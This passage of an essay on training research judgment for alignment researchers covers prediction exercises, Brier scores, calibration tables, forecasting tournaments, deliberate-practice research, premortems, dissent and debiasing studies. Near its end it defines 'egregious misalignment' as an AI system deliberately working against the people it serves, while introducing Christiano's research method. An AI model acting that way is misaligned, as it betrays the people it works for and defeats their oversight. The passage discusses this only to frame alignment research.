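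Nanda's favourite way to learn another researcher's mental model is to repeat it back in his own words and ask what he has missed, since people find it easier to correct a summary than to teach from scratch. He also suggests spending an hour with a blank document, writing out the case for a belief and then every objection to it. But he warns against trying to settle everything this way. Early on, he thought he had to work out for himself whether AI safety mattered and which research was best before he could take a job, and the stress nearly made him give up. His views developed mostly through research and talking to people.

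He isn't convinced that thinking for oneself leads to more accurate beliefs than trusting several people who have thought about the question for longer. He values it more for motivation and for the many small decisions within a project. He therefore separates what he believes from his own reasoning alone from what he believes after taking other people's views into account, and relies mainly on the second for big decisions.

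He says that if ten good researchers all disagree, it may be right to give each a 10% chance of being correct, but someone who fully adopts one view will get far more research done than someone who tries to act on all ten. Similarly, the researcher in the honesty example can spend months on the idea that honesty carries over while thinking it has only a 35% chance of being right. If a colleague asks whether to rely on the idea, the researcher should give the 35% figure.

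## Practising research decisions and scoring them

The researcher in the honesty example finished with three predictions and a probability for each. To improve, the researcher would need to make many more predictions and record honestly how they turned out. Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* suggests several ways to do this, and Neel Nanda has added others. Olah accepts that the exercises give worse feedback than carrying out an idea, but hopes to get orders of magnitude more of it. The evidence that the exercises work is thin, though Olah thinks they helped him and a few people he mentored.

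### Five exercises, fastest first

Before running an experiment, a researcher can write down what result they expect and why the experiment is worth running. Nanda recommends recording the reason because it makes a choice about priorities explicit enough to review later. He also suggests pausing before any experiment longer than half an hour to ask whether another would give the information sooner. Results arrive within hours or days, so a researcher can collect fifty predictions in a month or two. Scoring these predictions tests the researcher's mental model of the system, but does little to test whether they are studying the right system. They can also get an excellent score by running experiments with obvious results, though if they were 95% sure of a result beforehand, they should probably have run a different experiment.

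Practising on a paper takes an hour or two. In Nanda's version, the student reads the introduction, stops to predict the methods and main results, and then reads on. Where the paper's choices differ from the student's, the student tries to work out why. Since papers mostly report successes, a student who always predicts that the new method wins will nearly always be right. Predicting how large the improvement is, or which older method comes closest, is more informative.

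Pairs of competing methods avoid part of this problem, because one method in each pair has to lose. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* describes 11,488 such pairs from 724 leaderboards. A student who judged ten pairs every working day would get through 400 in eight weeks. This would teach them which methods score well on benchmarks, but it wouldn't help them judge whether a benchmark matters.

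The third exercise, also Nanda's, is to predict a mentor's answers. Before each meeting, the student writes down their questions, the answers they expect and the mentor's likely reasons. If the mentor says something unexpected, the student asks where the thought came from. This is like ShadowBox with a single live expert. The reasons matter because a student might correctly predict that the mentor will reject an experiment, but think the objection is cost when the mentor expects an ambiguous result. The student learns how this mentor thinks, and the mentor may be wrong.

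In Olah's first exercise, a mentor rates a list of research ideas from 1 to 10, then the mentor and student discuss the ones they still disagree on after some reflection. Nanda adds that students should rate the ideas privately before seeing the mentor's ratings. To produce the list, he suggests spending at least an hour with a blank document and aiming for 20 or more ideas. For the most promising ones, he asks how surprised he would be if he worked on the idea for a month and nothing interesting happened.

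The discussion is probably more useful than the ratings, since it shows whether the mentor knows something the student doesn't or just has different preferences. But nobody runs the experiments, so the ratings aren't checked against results. When Si and colleagues had researchers carry out ideas that experts had already rated, the early ratings barely predicted the ratings given after the work was done.

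The slowest exercise is to watch what happens when other people try the student's ideas. Olah points out that a researcher who brainstorms a lot will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they pursue. It can hurt to see someone else publish one, but the student gets feedback on the idea without doing the work. The student needs to have written down what they expected when they had the idea, or they will tend to remember having known the result all along. Of the five exercises, only this one checks a choice of problem against what happened when someone worked on it. The feedback is incomplete, though, because the other team's version will differ from the student's, failed attempts often go unpublished, and nobody may ever try the strangest ideas.

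### The Brier score

A student can score all of these predictions in the same way. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability stated for each event and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the stated probability, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe, rather than exaggerating or hedging.

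Suppose a student shows a mentor ten ideas and gives each an 80% chance of approval, having agreed with the mentor that approval means a rating of at least 7. The mentor approves six. Each approved idea adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each rejected idea adds 0.8² = 0.64, so the average score is 0.28, where lower is better. Saying 60% every time would have scored 0.24. The student also did worse than if they had said 50% every time, which favours neither outcome and always scores 0.25.

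The score of 0.24 isn't impressive either, since this student has learned how often the mentor approves ideas but can't tell which ones. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, separate the two skills using a standard formula:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Variability depends only on how often the events happen overall, so it reflects the difficulty of the questions. For example, a third student gives 80% to five ideas and 40% to the other five, and the mentor approves four of the first group and two of the second.

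| Student's forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Variability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every idea | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 60% for every idea | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five ideas, 40% for five | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Ten ideas are far too few to rank students. Even if each idea really has a 60% chance of approval, the mentor will approve eight or more about one time in six, and then the student who said 80% will score better than the one who said 60%.

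### Reading a calibration table

After a hundred or so predictions, a student can group them by stated probability and count how many came true. These numbers are invented.

| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 60% | 25 | 14 | 56% |
| 80% | 25 | 16 | 64% |
| 95% | 10 | 7 | 70% |

In a well-calibrated record, the first and last columns roughly match. This student is fine in the middle of the probability range and overconfident at the high end. When they say 80%, they should say something like 65%. The gap in the first row could easily be luck. But a forecaster whose 80% predictions really were 80% likely would get 16 or fewer out of 25 right only about one time in twenty, and the result in the bottom row would be even less likely by chance.

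The overall Brier score here is 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Perfect calibration with the same groups would lower it only to 0.23, so overconfidence is the smaller problem. The student mostly needs to get better at telling which predictions will come true. A separate table for each exercise would help, because someone could be well calibrated about experiments and bad at predicting mentors.

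The forecasters Mellers and colleagues studied were well calibrated overall, but least so when they were most certain. When they gave an answer a 100% probability soon after a question opened, it was correct only about 70% of the time.

### Getting cleaner answers from mentors

A mentor's verdict is a noisy answer key. If three mentors are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

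0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three mentors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If each is right only 62% of the time, which is roughly what the low agreement measured by Baig and colleagues would imply, the majority is right about 68% of the time. A majority vote would need about eleven of these weaker mentors to be right as often as one mentor who is right 80% of the time.

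The noise also makes a student's progress harder to detect. Suppose half the ideas on a long list are good and a student knows which. If the mentor is right 80% of the time, the student's best possible Brier score averages 0.16, and about 30 ideas are enough to distinguish the student from someone who says 50% every time. If the mentor is right 62% of the time, the best possible average rises to 0.24, and it would take roughly 260 ideas.

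The hard part is getting mentors to rate independently, because voting makes shared mistakes look more authoritative. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the majority vote of five experts was no more accurate than chance. A programme should at least choose mentors from different teams and collect their ratings before they talk to each other. It can also score students only on clear cases and use the ideas that divide mentors for discussion. When Baig and colleagues compared confident ratings of proposals written for different questions, other researchers agreed 64% of the time overall and 79% when the scores were two or more points apart.

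Answers taken from published results also need checking. Wen and colleagues had 16 students check the pairs an AI model extracted from papers, and over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of wrong answers they found fell from 11% to 2.5%. The most common error was misreading whether a higher or lower score was better. For example, a high attack success rate is good in a paper about attacks but bad in a paper about defences.

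### Forecasting tournaments

Nobody has run a trial of these exercises with alignment researchers. The closest evidence comes from a tournament that began in 2011, in which a US intelligence research agency had five university teams compete to forecast world events. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned their volunteers to receive training or not. The probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Over two years, the volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

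The table gives average Brier scores in the first year for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The researchers used a scale from 0 to 2, so the scores are twice what they would be on the scale above, and a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.50.

| Forecasters | Forecasts from the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
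| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| In a team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In a team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Forty-five minutes of training improved the early forecasts of people working alone by about 9%, and the benefit lasted for most of a year. That is a lot for such short training, but untrained people improved three times as much just by forecasting later, when they knew more. Working in a team also helped. In the second year, training still helped people who worked alone, but trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week.

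The project behind the trial, the Good Judgment Project, ran for four years. Its trained forecasters beat untrained ones by about 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in successive years, or roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. The comparisons excluded people who answered 30 questions or fewer, which could have slightly distorted the results. Forecasters who explained their answers by comparing the event with similar past events tended to be more accurate. An alignment researcher can do the same by asking how often similar new methods beat a simple baseline, before considering what is special about the method in question.

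All the forecasters could see their Brier scores, so the experiment tested the effect of the lesson, not the scoring. People who had taken part in an earlier year were not clearly more accurate than newcomers, which gives some reason to doubt that keeping score is enough. Forecasters who made more forecasts per question did better, but they may have been more motivated or benefited from updating as news came in. The safest reading is that a short lesson on probability works and that the added value of scored practice is uncertain.

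### How much does deliberate practice explain?

The broader case for practice comes largely from a 1993 study of violinists by Anders Ericsson and colleagues. They found that the most accomplished players had practised alone for thousands of hours more than the others. They argued that practice largely explains who becomes an expert, a claim psychologists have debated ever since.

In *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (2020), Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald give corrected figures from their meta-analysis of 88 studies. Deliberate practice accounted for 14% of the variance in performance overall. The share was highest in games (24%), music (23%) and sports (20%), and much lower in education (5%) and the professions (1%).

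Ericsson and Harwell object in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (2019) that most of those studies didn't measure deliberate practice. They define it as practice in which a qualified teacher sets tasks for one student, who has a clear goal in mind, gets immediate feedback and makes repeated attempts. They call the same work without such a teacher purposeful practice, and just doing the activity naïve practice. When they kept only studies of individual practice aimed at an objectively measurable skill, practice accounted for 29% of the differences in performance, or 61% after they corrected for errors in the performance measures and in people's estimates of their practice.

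Much of the gap between 29% and 61% depends on a guess about how well people remember their practice. Ericsson and Harwell set the reliability of these memories at 0.6, partly because musicians and chess players could only roughly estimate even their current weekly hours. Hambrick and colleagues point out that Ericsson had previously put it at 0.7 to 0.8 or higher. At 0.8, the 61% falls to about 46%. Hambrick and colleagues also complain that Ericsson rejected studies he had earlier used to support his theory.

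In *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, Ericsson's side replied that Macnamara and Hambrick had themselves co-authored an analysis in which practice-related variables explained over half the differences in peak chess rating. However, the violinists in the original study may have been unusual. The effect in that study was 0.70, while the average correlation across studies of music was 0.48, according to *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*.

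For someone deciding whether to practise, the dispute matters less than it seems, because both sides agree that training can improve a person enormously. One student went from remembering 7 digits to 79 after more than 200 hours of practice. The percentages measure how much of the difference between people is explained by hours of practice, and everyone could improve with practice even if that figure were zero. They also come from correlations, which could arise because talented people practise more.

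The 1% figure for professions is more worrying, because research is a profession. It could mean that practice does little there, or that nobody has measured professional skill well. Ericsson and Harwell exclude performance measures based on subjective ratings, which are nearly all we have for measuring skill at choosing research problems. By their definition, deliberate practice of research judgment is not yet possible, because no teacher has methods proven to work. The exercises here are purposeful practice at best. Fortunately, in the studies they kept, deliberate practice (.56) and purposeful practice (.51) did not clearly differ in their correlation with performance.

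Experience alone is a poor substitute for practising research decisions or scoring them. Ericsson and Harwell describe older expert pianists who played no better than younger experts, despite having practised for an average of 57,739 hours compared with 17,927. Much of the older pianists' later practice only maintained what they could already do.

### Plans that need an assumption to be true

Predicting single results doesn't teach people to judge a whole plan. Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on planning, tested this with the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Players normally solve its levels by moving around and seeing what happens. Arnold asked them instead to write out a complete solution, with a probability for each step, before touching anything.

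Three fairly young alignment researchers tried it, one at a time. Each looked at a hard level for a while, decided that it was impossible unless some doubtful assumption held, and gave that assumption about a 70% chance of being true. The plan that relied on it failed. They found another doubtful assumption, gave it about 70% as well, and failed again. In all, they made nine such predictions and got every one wrong. Only one of the three lowered the number, to 60%. If those probabilities had been right and the attempts independent, the chance of nine failures in a row would have been less than 1 in 30,000.

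Their reasoning had some merit, because a puzzle always has a solution, so ruling out some ideas makes the remaining ones more likely. But they wrongly assumed that they had thought of all the alternatives. A research problem may have no solution, so "otherwise this project can't work" is no evidence that an idea is right.

A later group included more experienced people and seemed to do better. One person solved the level at the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low probability of success. A third made three attempts, giving each about a 50% chance, and was shaken by how unexpected the errors were. These were informal sessions with a handful of people, and puzzle designers set traps on purpose. Even so, it is easy to recognise research plans that go from "this has to be true" to "this is probably true".

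Researchers can use the same exercise on a real project by listing everything that must be true for it to succeed and giving each item a probability before considering whether they want to do it. Four independent assumptions at 70% each leave a 24% chance that all of them hold. The project may still be worth trying, but the researcher should test the weakest assumption first. Arnold became good at a calibration game within a couple of hours but found that the skill didn't carry over very well to questions Arnold cared about, so a student who does well on puzzles should still score their predictions about their own projects.

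### Short projects or ambitious ones

Nanda tells beginners to start with throwaway projects of one to five days. After two to four weeks of these, he advises moving on to sprints of one or two weeks. They should review each sprint and switch to another project unless the current one is going very well. He thinks they shouldn't worry about choosing good problems at first, and can get one from a mentor or extend a published paper.

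Short projects give students far more practice at making research decisions. In twelve weeks, a student could finish six or seven three-day projects and then four two-week sprints. A student who spent the same time on one ambitious project would find out about at most one choice of problem. Olah gives a related warning about waiting for a brilliant insight before starting hands-on work, and suggests helping with someone else's project as a way to begin.

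However, short projects favour ideas that show results quickly. Someone who abandons every idea after two weeks will never learn which ones needed three months, and may come to prefer the kind of easily checked problem that critics of the field complain about. Boaz Barak, whom Olah quotes, offers one way to avoid this. He likes projects that reach 20% of a goal with 80% of the work, and looks for a small problem that captures the main obstacle, even if the result won't sound impressive. A beginner with an ambitious idea could spend a week on the part most likely to make it fail.

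Research on top performers offers weak support for varied practice. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier studies, mostly of young and sub-elite performers, linked higher performance with more practice in a single discipline. The pattern seems to change at the very top. RPTU's *Is talented youth nurtured the wrong way?* reports that world-class performers had practised more disciplines when young, and progressed more gradually, than people just below their level. Switching between sports or subjects as a child is very different from switching between interpretability projects, and the finding only compares world-class performers with those just below them. Still, it gives some reason not to worry too much about slow early progress.

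Nanda's order makes sense for most beginners, with one change. After the first couple of months, they should keep working on at least one uncertain project well past the point where they would normally stop, and write down beforehand what they expect to learn from the extra time.

### Learning to please the mentor

Three of the five exercises reward a student for agreeing with published work or with a mentor, and students are good at working out what earns approval. Olah describes PhD students who adjust their interests until their adviser will accept them. Their ideas become compromises, and they lose the chance to develop their own taste. Olah suggests moving to a group that shares their interests, or wholeheartedly adopting the current group's interests for a while and trying to choose well within them.

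Christian Szegedy told Olah that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began as ideas that others called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov advises students not to listen to established researchers, though he admits that this advice undermines itself. Olah sees a lot of truth in Szegedy's view but warns about survivorship bias, since we rarely hear from people who ignored their mentors and were wrong.

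A student can guard against this by predicting both how likely the mentor is to approve each idea and how likely the idea is to work. If the two numbers are always the same, the student has probably stopped judging separately whether ideas will work. The ideas where the numbers differ most are the ones worth keeping, because when someone eventually tries one, the student finds out whether the mentor's taste or their own was the better guide.

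It also helps if the mentor writes down what result they expect from the student's next experiment. The mentor will sometimes be wrong, and seeing when this happens helps the student learn where deference is justified. Students who see only their own errors will tend to assume that the mentor makes none.

### An example schedule

This eight-week schedule is an untested illustration. It assumes a student who does research full time, has one regular mentor and can occasionally get ratings from two others.

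| Week | Research | Practice | Predictions to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A three-day project extending a published paper | One-hour lesson on probability and base rates; predict each experiment | 10 |
| 2 | A three-day project on a problem from the mentor | Predict each experiment and five results from each of two papers | 20 |
| 3 | A three-day project in a different area | The same, plus five of the mentor's answers | 25 |
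| 4 | Review the three projects | Write 20 ideas, predict how three mentors will rate them, discuss the biggest gaps; make a first calibration table | 20 |
| 5–6 | A two-week sprint on one idea, with a probability for each assumption | Predict each experiment and the mentor's answers | 30 |
| 7 | Continue if the sprint is going very well, otherwise start another | Predict each experiment and judge 15 pairs of published methods | 25 |
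| 8 | Write up the results, including the failures | Repeat the exercise from week 4 with 20 new ideas; make a second calibration table | 20 |

The student ends up with 150 scored predictions, enough to spot serious overconfidence. The two lists of 20 ideas are too short to tell whether the student has become better at choosing problems. They are still worth keeping, along with the student's original predictions, because other people will try some of the 40 ideas over the next few years.

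## Criticising a mental model: which practices transfer

Scoring predictions shows researchers how often they are wrong, but not which part of their mental model is at fault. Model critique, meaning any set procedure for finding such faults, is supposed to catch them before the result comes in. Psychologists have tested several of these procedures, mostly on students and on problems very unlike research.

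### Near and far transfer

Transfer is improvement on tasks other than the ones a person practised. It is near if the new tasks are similar to the old ones and far if they aren't. *Adieu Bias* gives an example of near transfer. French speakers received short explanations of three kinds of trick question. In one, people had to work out the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, not 10. After the explanations, most participants could solve new questions with the same structure, often at their first guess. Becoming quicker to spot a badly designed experiment would have been far transfer.

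Far transfer is difficult because people have to notice, with no prompt, that an old lesson applies to something that looks new. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, use the rule that a correlation alone doesn't establish a cause as an example. Someone can accept this rule and still judge capital punishment by ideology and an exercise programme by personal experience, without seeing that the rule applies to both. Transfer is also difficult because much of expertise consists of patterns that are useful in only one field, like the groupings of pieces a chess master recognises.

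Psychologists also rarely test for far transfer. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, reviewed training to reduce cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgment. Of the 52 articles they screened, 12 properly checked whether the benefit lasted at least two weeks. Only one of those also checked whether it carried over to a realistic task unlike the training.

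A practice is worth borrowing if it made people more accurate, not just less confident. It also matters who tried it, since a method that helps undergraduates may not help professionals. Finally, the conditions that made the practice work need to exist in alignment research. For example, a game can correct every mistake within seconds, but researchers choosing an agenda don't get feedback that quickly.

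Lowering people's confidence helps only if they were overconfident. A forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.16. If they drop to 60% after a critique and are still right 80% of the time, their score worsens to 0.20. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* mentions the worry that the structured techniques used in intelligence analysis might likewise replace overconfidence with underconfidence.

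### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People in this position usually find more flaws in the study they disagree with and come away surer of their original view. Telling the participants to be as fair as possible did little. It helped more to have them ask, at each step, whether they would have rated the study the same way if identical methods had produced the opposite result.

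In the second experiment, people chose questions to find out whether someone was an extravert. They tended to choose questions about extraverted behaviour, but did so less when the materials also brought introversion to mind. The two experiments had 150 participants in total. The method probably works better than asking people to be fair because most people already believe they are being fair, and the method gives them something specific to do.

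Arguing against an idea has also helped experts, at least with anchoring, the pull of a suggested number on a person's own estimate. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that a suggested value influenced experts less if they first listed arguments against it.

None of this shows that people got closer to the truth. Lord and colleagues measured even-handedness, and someone can be even-handed by treating a good study and a bad one alike.

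*What happened and what proves you wrong?* (Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related method on a problem that did have a right answer. In the experiment, 293 current and future German police officers assessed a real Dutch case in which a court had convicted an innocent man. They then read new evidence, which left the main suspect at most seven minutes to find two children, attack them and escape. Half of the officers explained how the new evidence supported their first answer, and half explained how it contradicted it.

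Looking for contradictions didn't change how guilty the officers thought the innocent man was, but it did lead them to propose more next steps that could prove their theory wrong. The case may have created too little bias to reduce. In a small pilot study, readers rated the main suspect's guilt at 51 out of 100 and an unknown person's at 41, which was not a clear difference. Most of the officers were also still in training.

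This result is disappointing for a detective who has to decide today whether to charge someone, but better for a researcher, who can run the next experiment. However, Lenz and colleagues didn't test whether the steps the officers proposed would have led them to the real attacker.

In an experiment by O'Brien, people became less biased when they had to say why their first theory might be wrong, but not when they only thought of other theories. A researcher who has listed rival explanations should therefore also write down the best evidence against their favourite.

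### The premortem

Gary Klein, who studied the intuition of fire commanders, also devised the premortem, which a team holds before committing to a plan. The later steps here follow a guide by The Uncertainty Project.

1. Everyone imagines that the project has already failed.
2. Each person privately writes down why.
3. They read their reasons aloud, and someone records them without any debate.
4. The group clarifies the reasons and puts similar ones together.
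5. If they wish, they give each reason a probability. They then decide which risks need a backup plan and which assumptions need a test.

The team assumes that failure has already happened and tries to explain it, rather than asking what might go wrong. This may also make it easier for a junior member to mention a doubt.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem method in 2010. According to Collins's summary in *The premortem*, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five approaches. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

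The students may have fixed the plan or just felt better about it. Nobody carried the plan out, so the experiment measured only their confidence and couldn't show whether they had been too confident at the start.

Collins also quotes a stronger claim, that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. The source is a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, which is better evidence that people think of more reasons when they treat an outcome as certain than that their reasons are more accurate. Extra reasons are still useful in a premortem, even though they may not be correct.

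*Improving Planning* came closer to measuring results. In it, 52 Army cadets worked in teams to plan and carry out six field exercises, half with a premortem and half with a standard military procedure. The study had too few teams to show whether premortems make plans more likely to succeed, and a half-hour exercise is very different from a year of research.

A premortem also depends on what the participants know about how projects fail. Newcomers tend to give reasons that apply to any project, such as bugs or a lack of time, while someone who abandoned a similar project last year can name the week it went wrong.

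### Assigned and sincere dissent

A team that agrees too easily can ask one member to argue against the plan as a devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that this works as well as real disagreement and ran experiments to compare the two.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant discussed with a group how much compensation someone should receive. Two other members seemed to agree with the participant that it should be low. A third either agreed too or argued for a high sum. When the third member disagreed, the participant learned either that this person meant it or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The preprogrammed arguments for a high sum were the same either way. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

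People who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their own side. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then compared the number and quality of solutions people produced. Sincere dissent produced better results than a devil's advocate whose real opinion nobody knew. It also did better than one known to believe the assigned position, so the role itself seems to weaken the argument.

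In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She also says a dissenter can free others to think for themselves even when the dissenter is wrong.

A compensation case has no correct answer, so these experiments measured thinking rather than accuracy. Other psychologists had 135 three-person groups choose among four job candidates. Each member had different information, and a group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups that initially disagreed did better, even when no member had favoured the right candidate. This is the best evidence that any practice discussed here leads to more correct decisions. However, each group already had all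 the information it needed, which is rarely true in research.

Assigned critics can still be useful. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two plans built on opposing assumptions. Across 25 groups, devil's advocacy led to better assumptions but took longer. The study didn't compare either method with sincere dissent.

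Dutch police introduced a more serious version after the wrongful conviction in Lenz's case. An investigator from outside the team checks whether the evidence supports the team's theory and whether the team had good reasons to rule out other theories. Lenz and colleagues report that this can encourage reflection, but that the effects are subtle and depend heavily on whether the team's leader is open to criticism.

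Alignment researchers often sincerely disagree with each other. A team working on quick experiments could show its plan to someone who thinks such experiments mostly don't address the important problems, and theorists could show theirs to someone who thinks the same of theory. A critic like this may attack the whole agenda when the team wanted help with one experiment, so it helps to ask what result they expect and why. The team can then run the experiment and find out who was right. Teammates can do some of this too, as the pairs of researchers in TASTE may have done when they discussed which of their judgments were solid, but they are likely to share assumptions.

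### Training people to avoid bias

*Debiasing Decisions. Improved Decision Making With A Single Training Intervention* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested a video game in which the player looks for a missing neighbour and makes decisions that tempt them into three common biases. After each level, players see how biased they were, learn how to avoid the biases and do practice problems with immediate feedback. Playing the game reduced all three biases, more than a training video did, and the benefit remained eight weeks later. But the tests used questions designed to detect those biases, so the improvement was near transfer.

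*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) reports the only test of far transfer in Korteling's review. The participants were 290 graduate business students who had signed up to play the game. Before or after playing, they also decided, in an ordinary class, whether a racing team should enter a race or withdraw. Nobody told them that this exercise was connected to the game.

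The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The possible winnings favour racing, but a student who compares two awkwardly drawn graphs will see that the engine is almost certain to fail in such cold weather. Of the students who hadn't yet played the game, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of those who had. The difference was 13 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2 to 25, and most of the students who had played the game still got the answer wrong.

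The students chose their own training sessions, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The trained students also scored higher on a test of how carefully people reflect. Sellier and colleagues found that the benefit remained after adjusting for scores on this test and for grades. Among students who played within a day of the case, the gap was larger (50% compared with 86%), but only 14 of those students were untrained.

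Korteling and colleagues suspect that the students had learned a "trick" of looking for contrary evidence when somebody gives them a hypothesis. They doubt that this would reduce the broader habit of noticing and remembering whatever fits one's beliefs. They also understate the result by reading it as 19% of students showing transfer, when it means that trained students were 19% less likely to choose to race. A trick that people remember weeks later, in a different setting and with no reminder, would be well worth teaching to researchers.

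A bigger problem is that the cautious choice was the right one. The trained students were less confident and wrote fewer arguments for racing (1.5 on average, compared with 2.1), but not clearly more arguments against it. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence didn't explain the better decisions. Still, one case can't separate good judgment from a general reluctance to take risks, and a second case in which racing was the right choice would have helped. Training that made alignment researchers abandon good projects as readily as bad ones would also pass a test like this.

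Some evidence suggests that professionals can improve too. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave a 40-minute session to 71 analysts who assess threats such as floods and pandemics for a European government. They made up more than half of all such analysts in the country. Confirmation bias fell by about as much among them as among 118 master's students. The main exercise was the racing case that Sellier had used as a test.

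This study had no untrained group, so some of the gain could have come from answering similar questions twice. Korteling and colleagues describe an experiment in which people became less biased between tests after watching a video unrelated to bias. Heerma van Voss and colleagues also didn't check whether the analysts' forecasts improved.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found a small average benefit across many trials. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations, so the average trained student did better than about 60% of untrained ones. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of methodological bias. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, by the same reviewers, adds that training hardly reduced confirmation bias, but that training with good feedback worked well against overconfidence. These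 results are encouraging for researchers who score their predictions, but they are also a reason not to expect too much from Sellier's result.

Longer practice on a few simple rules looks more promising. Bishop and colleagues compared 113 students in a critical thinking class with 284 in other philosophy classes. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case so that students would agree to it, then mixed in cases where the rule was harder to recognise for the rest of the semester. One rule was to ignore money and effort that nobody can recover. Students rated how strongly such losses supported continuing with a plan, on a scale from 1 to 7. The trained group's average fell from 5.4 to 1.4, while the other group's stayed at about 5.5.

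Sixteen months later, on a new question, the averages were 1.9 and 4.2. Three of the other four rules showed similar lasting gains. But only 94 students answered the follow-up, and they had chosen their own classes. The questions also had the same format as before, so this is weak evidence of far transfer. The trained students had also become somewhat more doubtful of a good argument, rating it 5.6 compared with 6.3.

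*A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* reports a similar lasting benefit among high school students, who were less likely to see a cause where there was none, even on a task the lesson hadn't covered.

A mentor could copy Bishop's method with a rule such as "no causal claim without a control". They could start with an experiment that obviously lacks a comparison group, then return to the rule over the following months with papers where the missing comparison is much harder to see.

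### Missing knowledge or bias?

Some medical educators think that training doctors to avoid bias addresses the wrong cause of errors. In a 2017 review of diagnostic errors, Geoffrey Norman and colleagues accepted that experimenters can induce biases in doctors, but found little evidence about how many real errors such biases cause. Doctors make fewer errors as they learn more. Teaching them to recognise biases had not reduced errors, but exercises that helped them reorganise their knowledge had small but consistent benefits.

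People can also be too quick to see bias after something has gone wrong. In an experiment by Laura Zwaan and colleagues, doctors identified about twice as many biases in a case when its outcome suggested that the diagnosis had been wrong. A research team reviewing a failed project can just as easily blame confirmation bias for a decision it would have praised if the project had succeeded.

If Norman is right, a student who wants to find the flaw in an experiment should learn more about experiments. The evidence from chess supports this, since masters who refuted more of their own plans probably did so because they knew more chess. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes a study in which social science students improved more at statistical reasoning during their degrees than humanities or natural science students did. Learning a subject may reduce some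 biases without any separate training.

The best reply is that people often fail to use what they know. The chess players who missed the shorter checkmate knew enough to find it, since players of the same strength found it easily once the familiar one was removed. Bishop's students likewise accepted the rules from the start but had to learn when to apply them. Norman's evidence also counts mainly against teaching people about biases, which Korteling and colleagues agree isn't enough, and less against repeated practice with feedback.

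Both kinds of error surely happen in alignment research, and they need different remedies. After a mistake, a mentor can ask whether the researcher would have thought of the right explanation if asked for alternatives at the time. If so, a routine prompt may prevent the next mistake. If the researcher had never heard of the explanation, self-criticism would not have produced it, and they needed to consult a better-informed colleague or read a few more papers. This second case is probably more common among newcomers.

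### Telling a story in which the plan fails

Alignment theorists have their own form of critique, which Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains in *My research methodology*. He aims to find a way to train AI systems that avoids "egregious misalignment", which roughly means a system deliberately working against the people it is supposed to serve.

1. Propose a training algorithm that might work.
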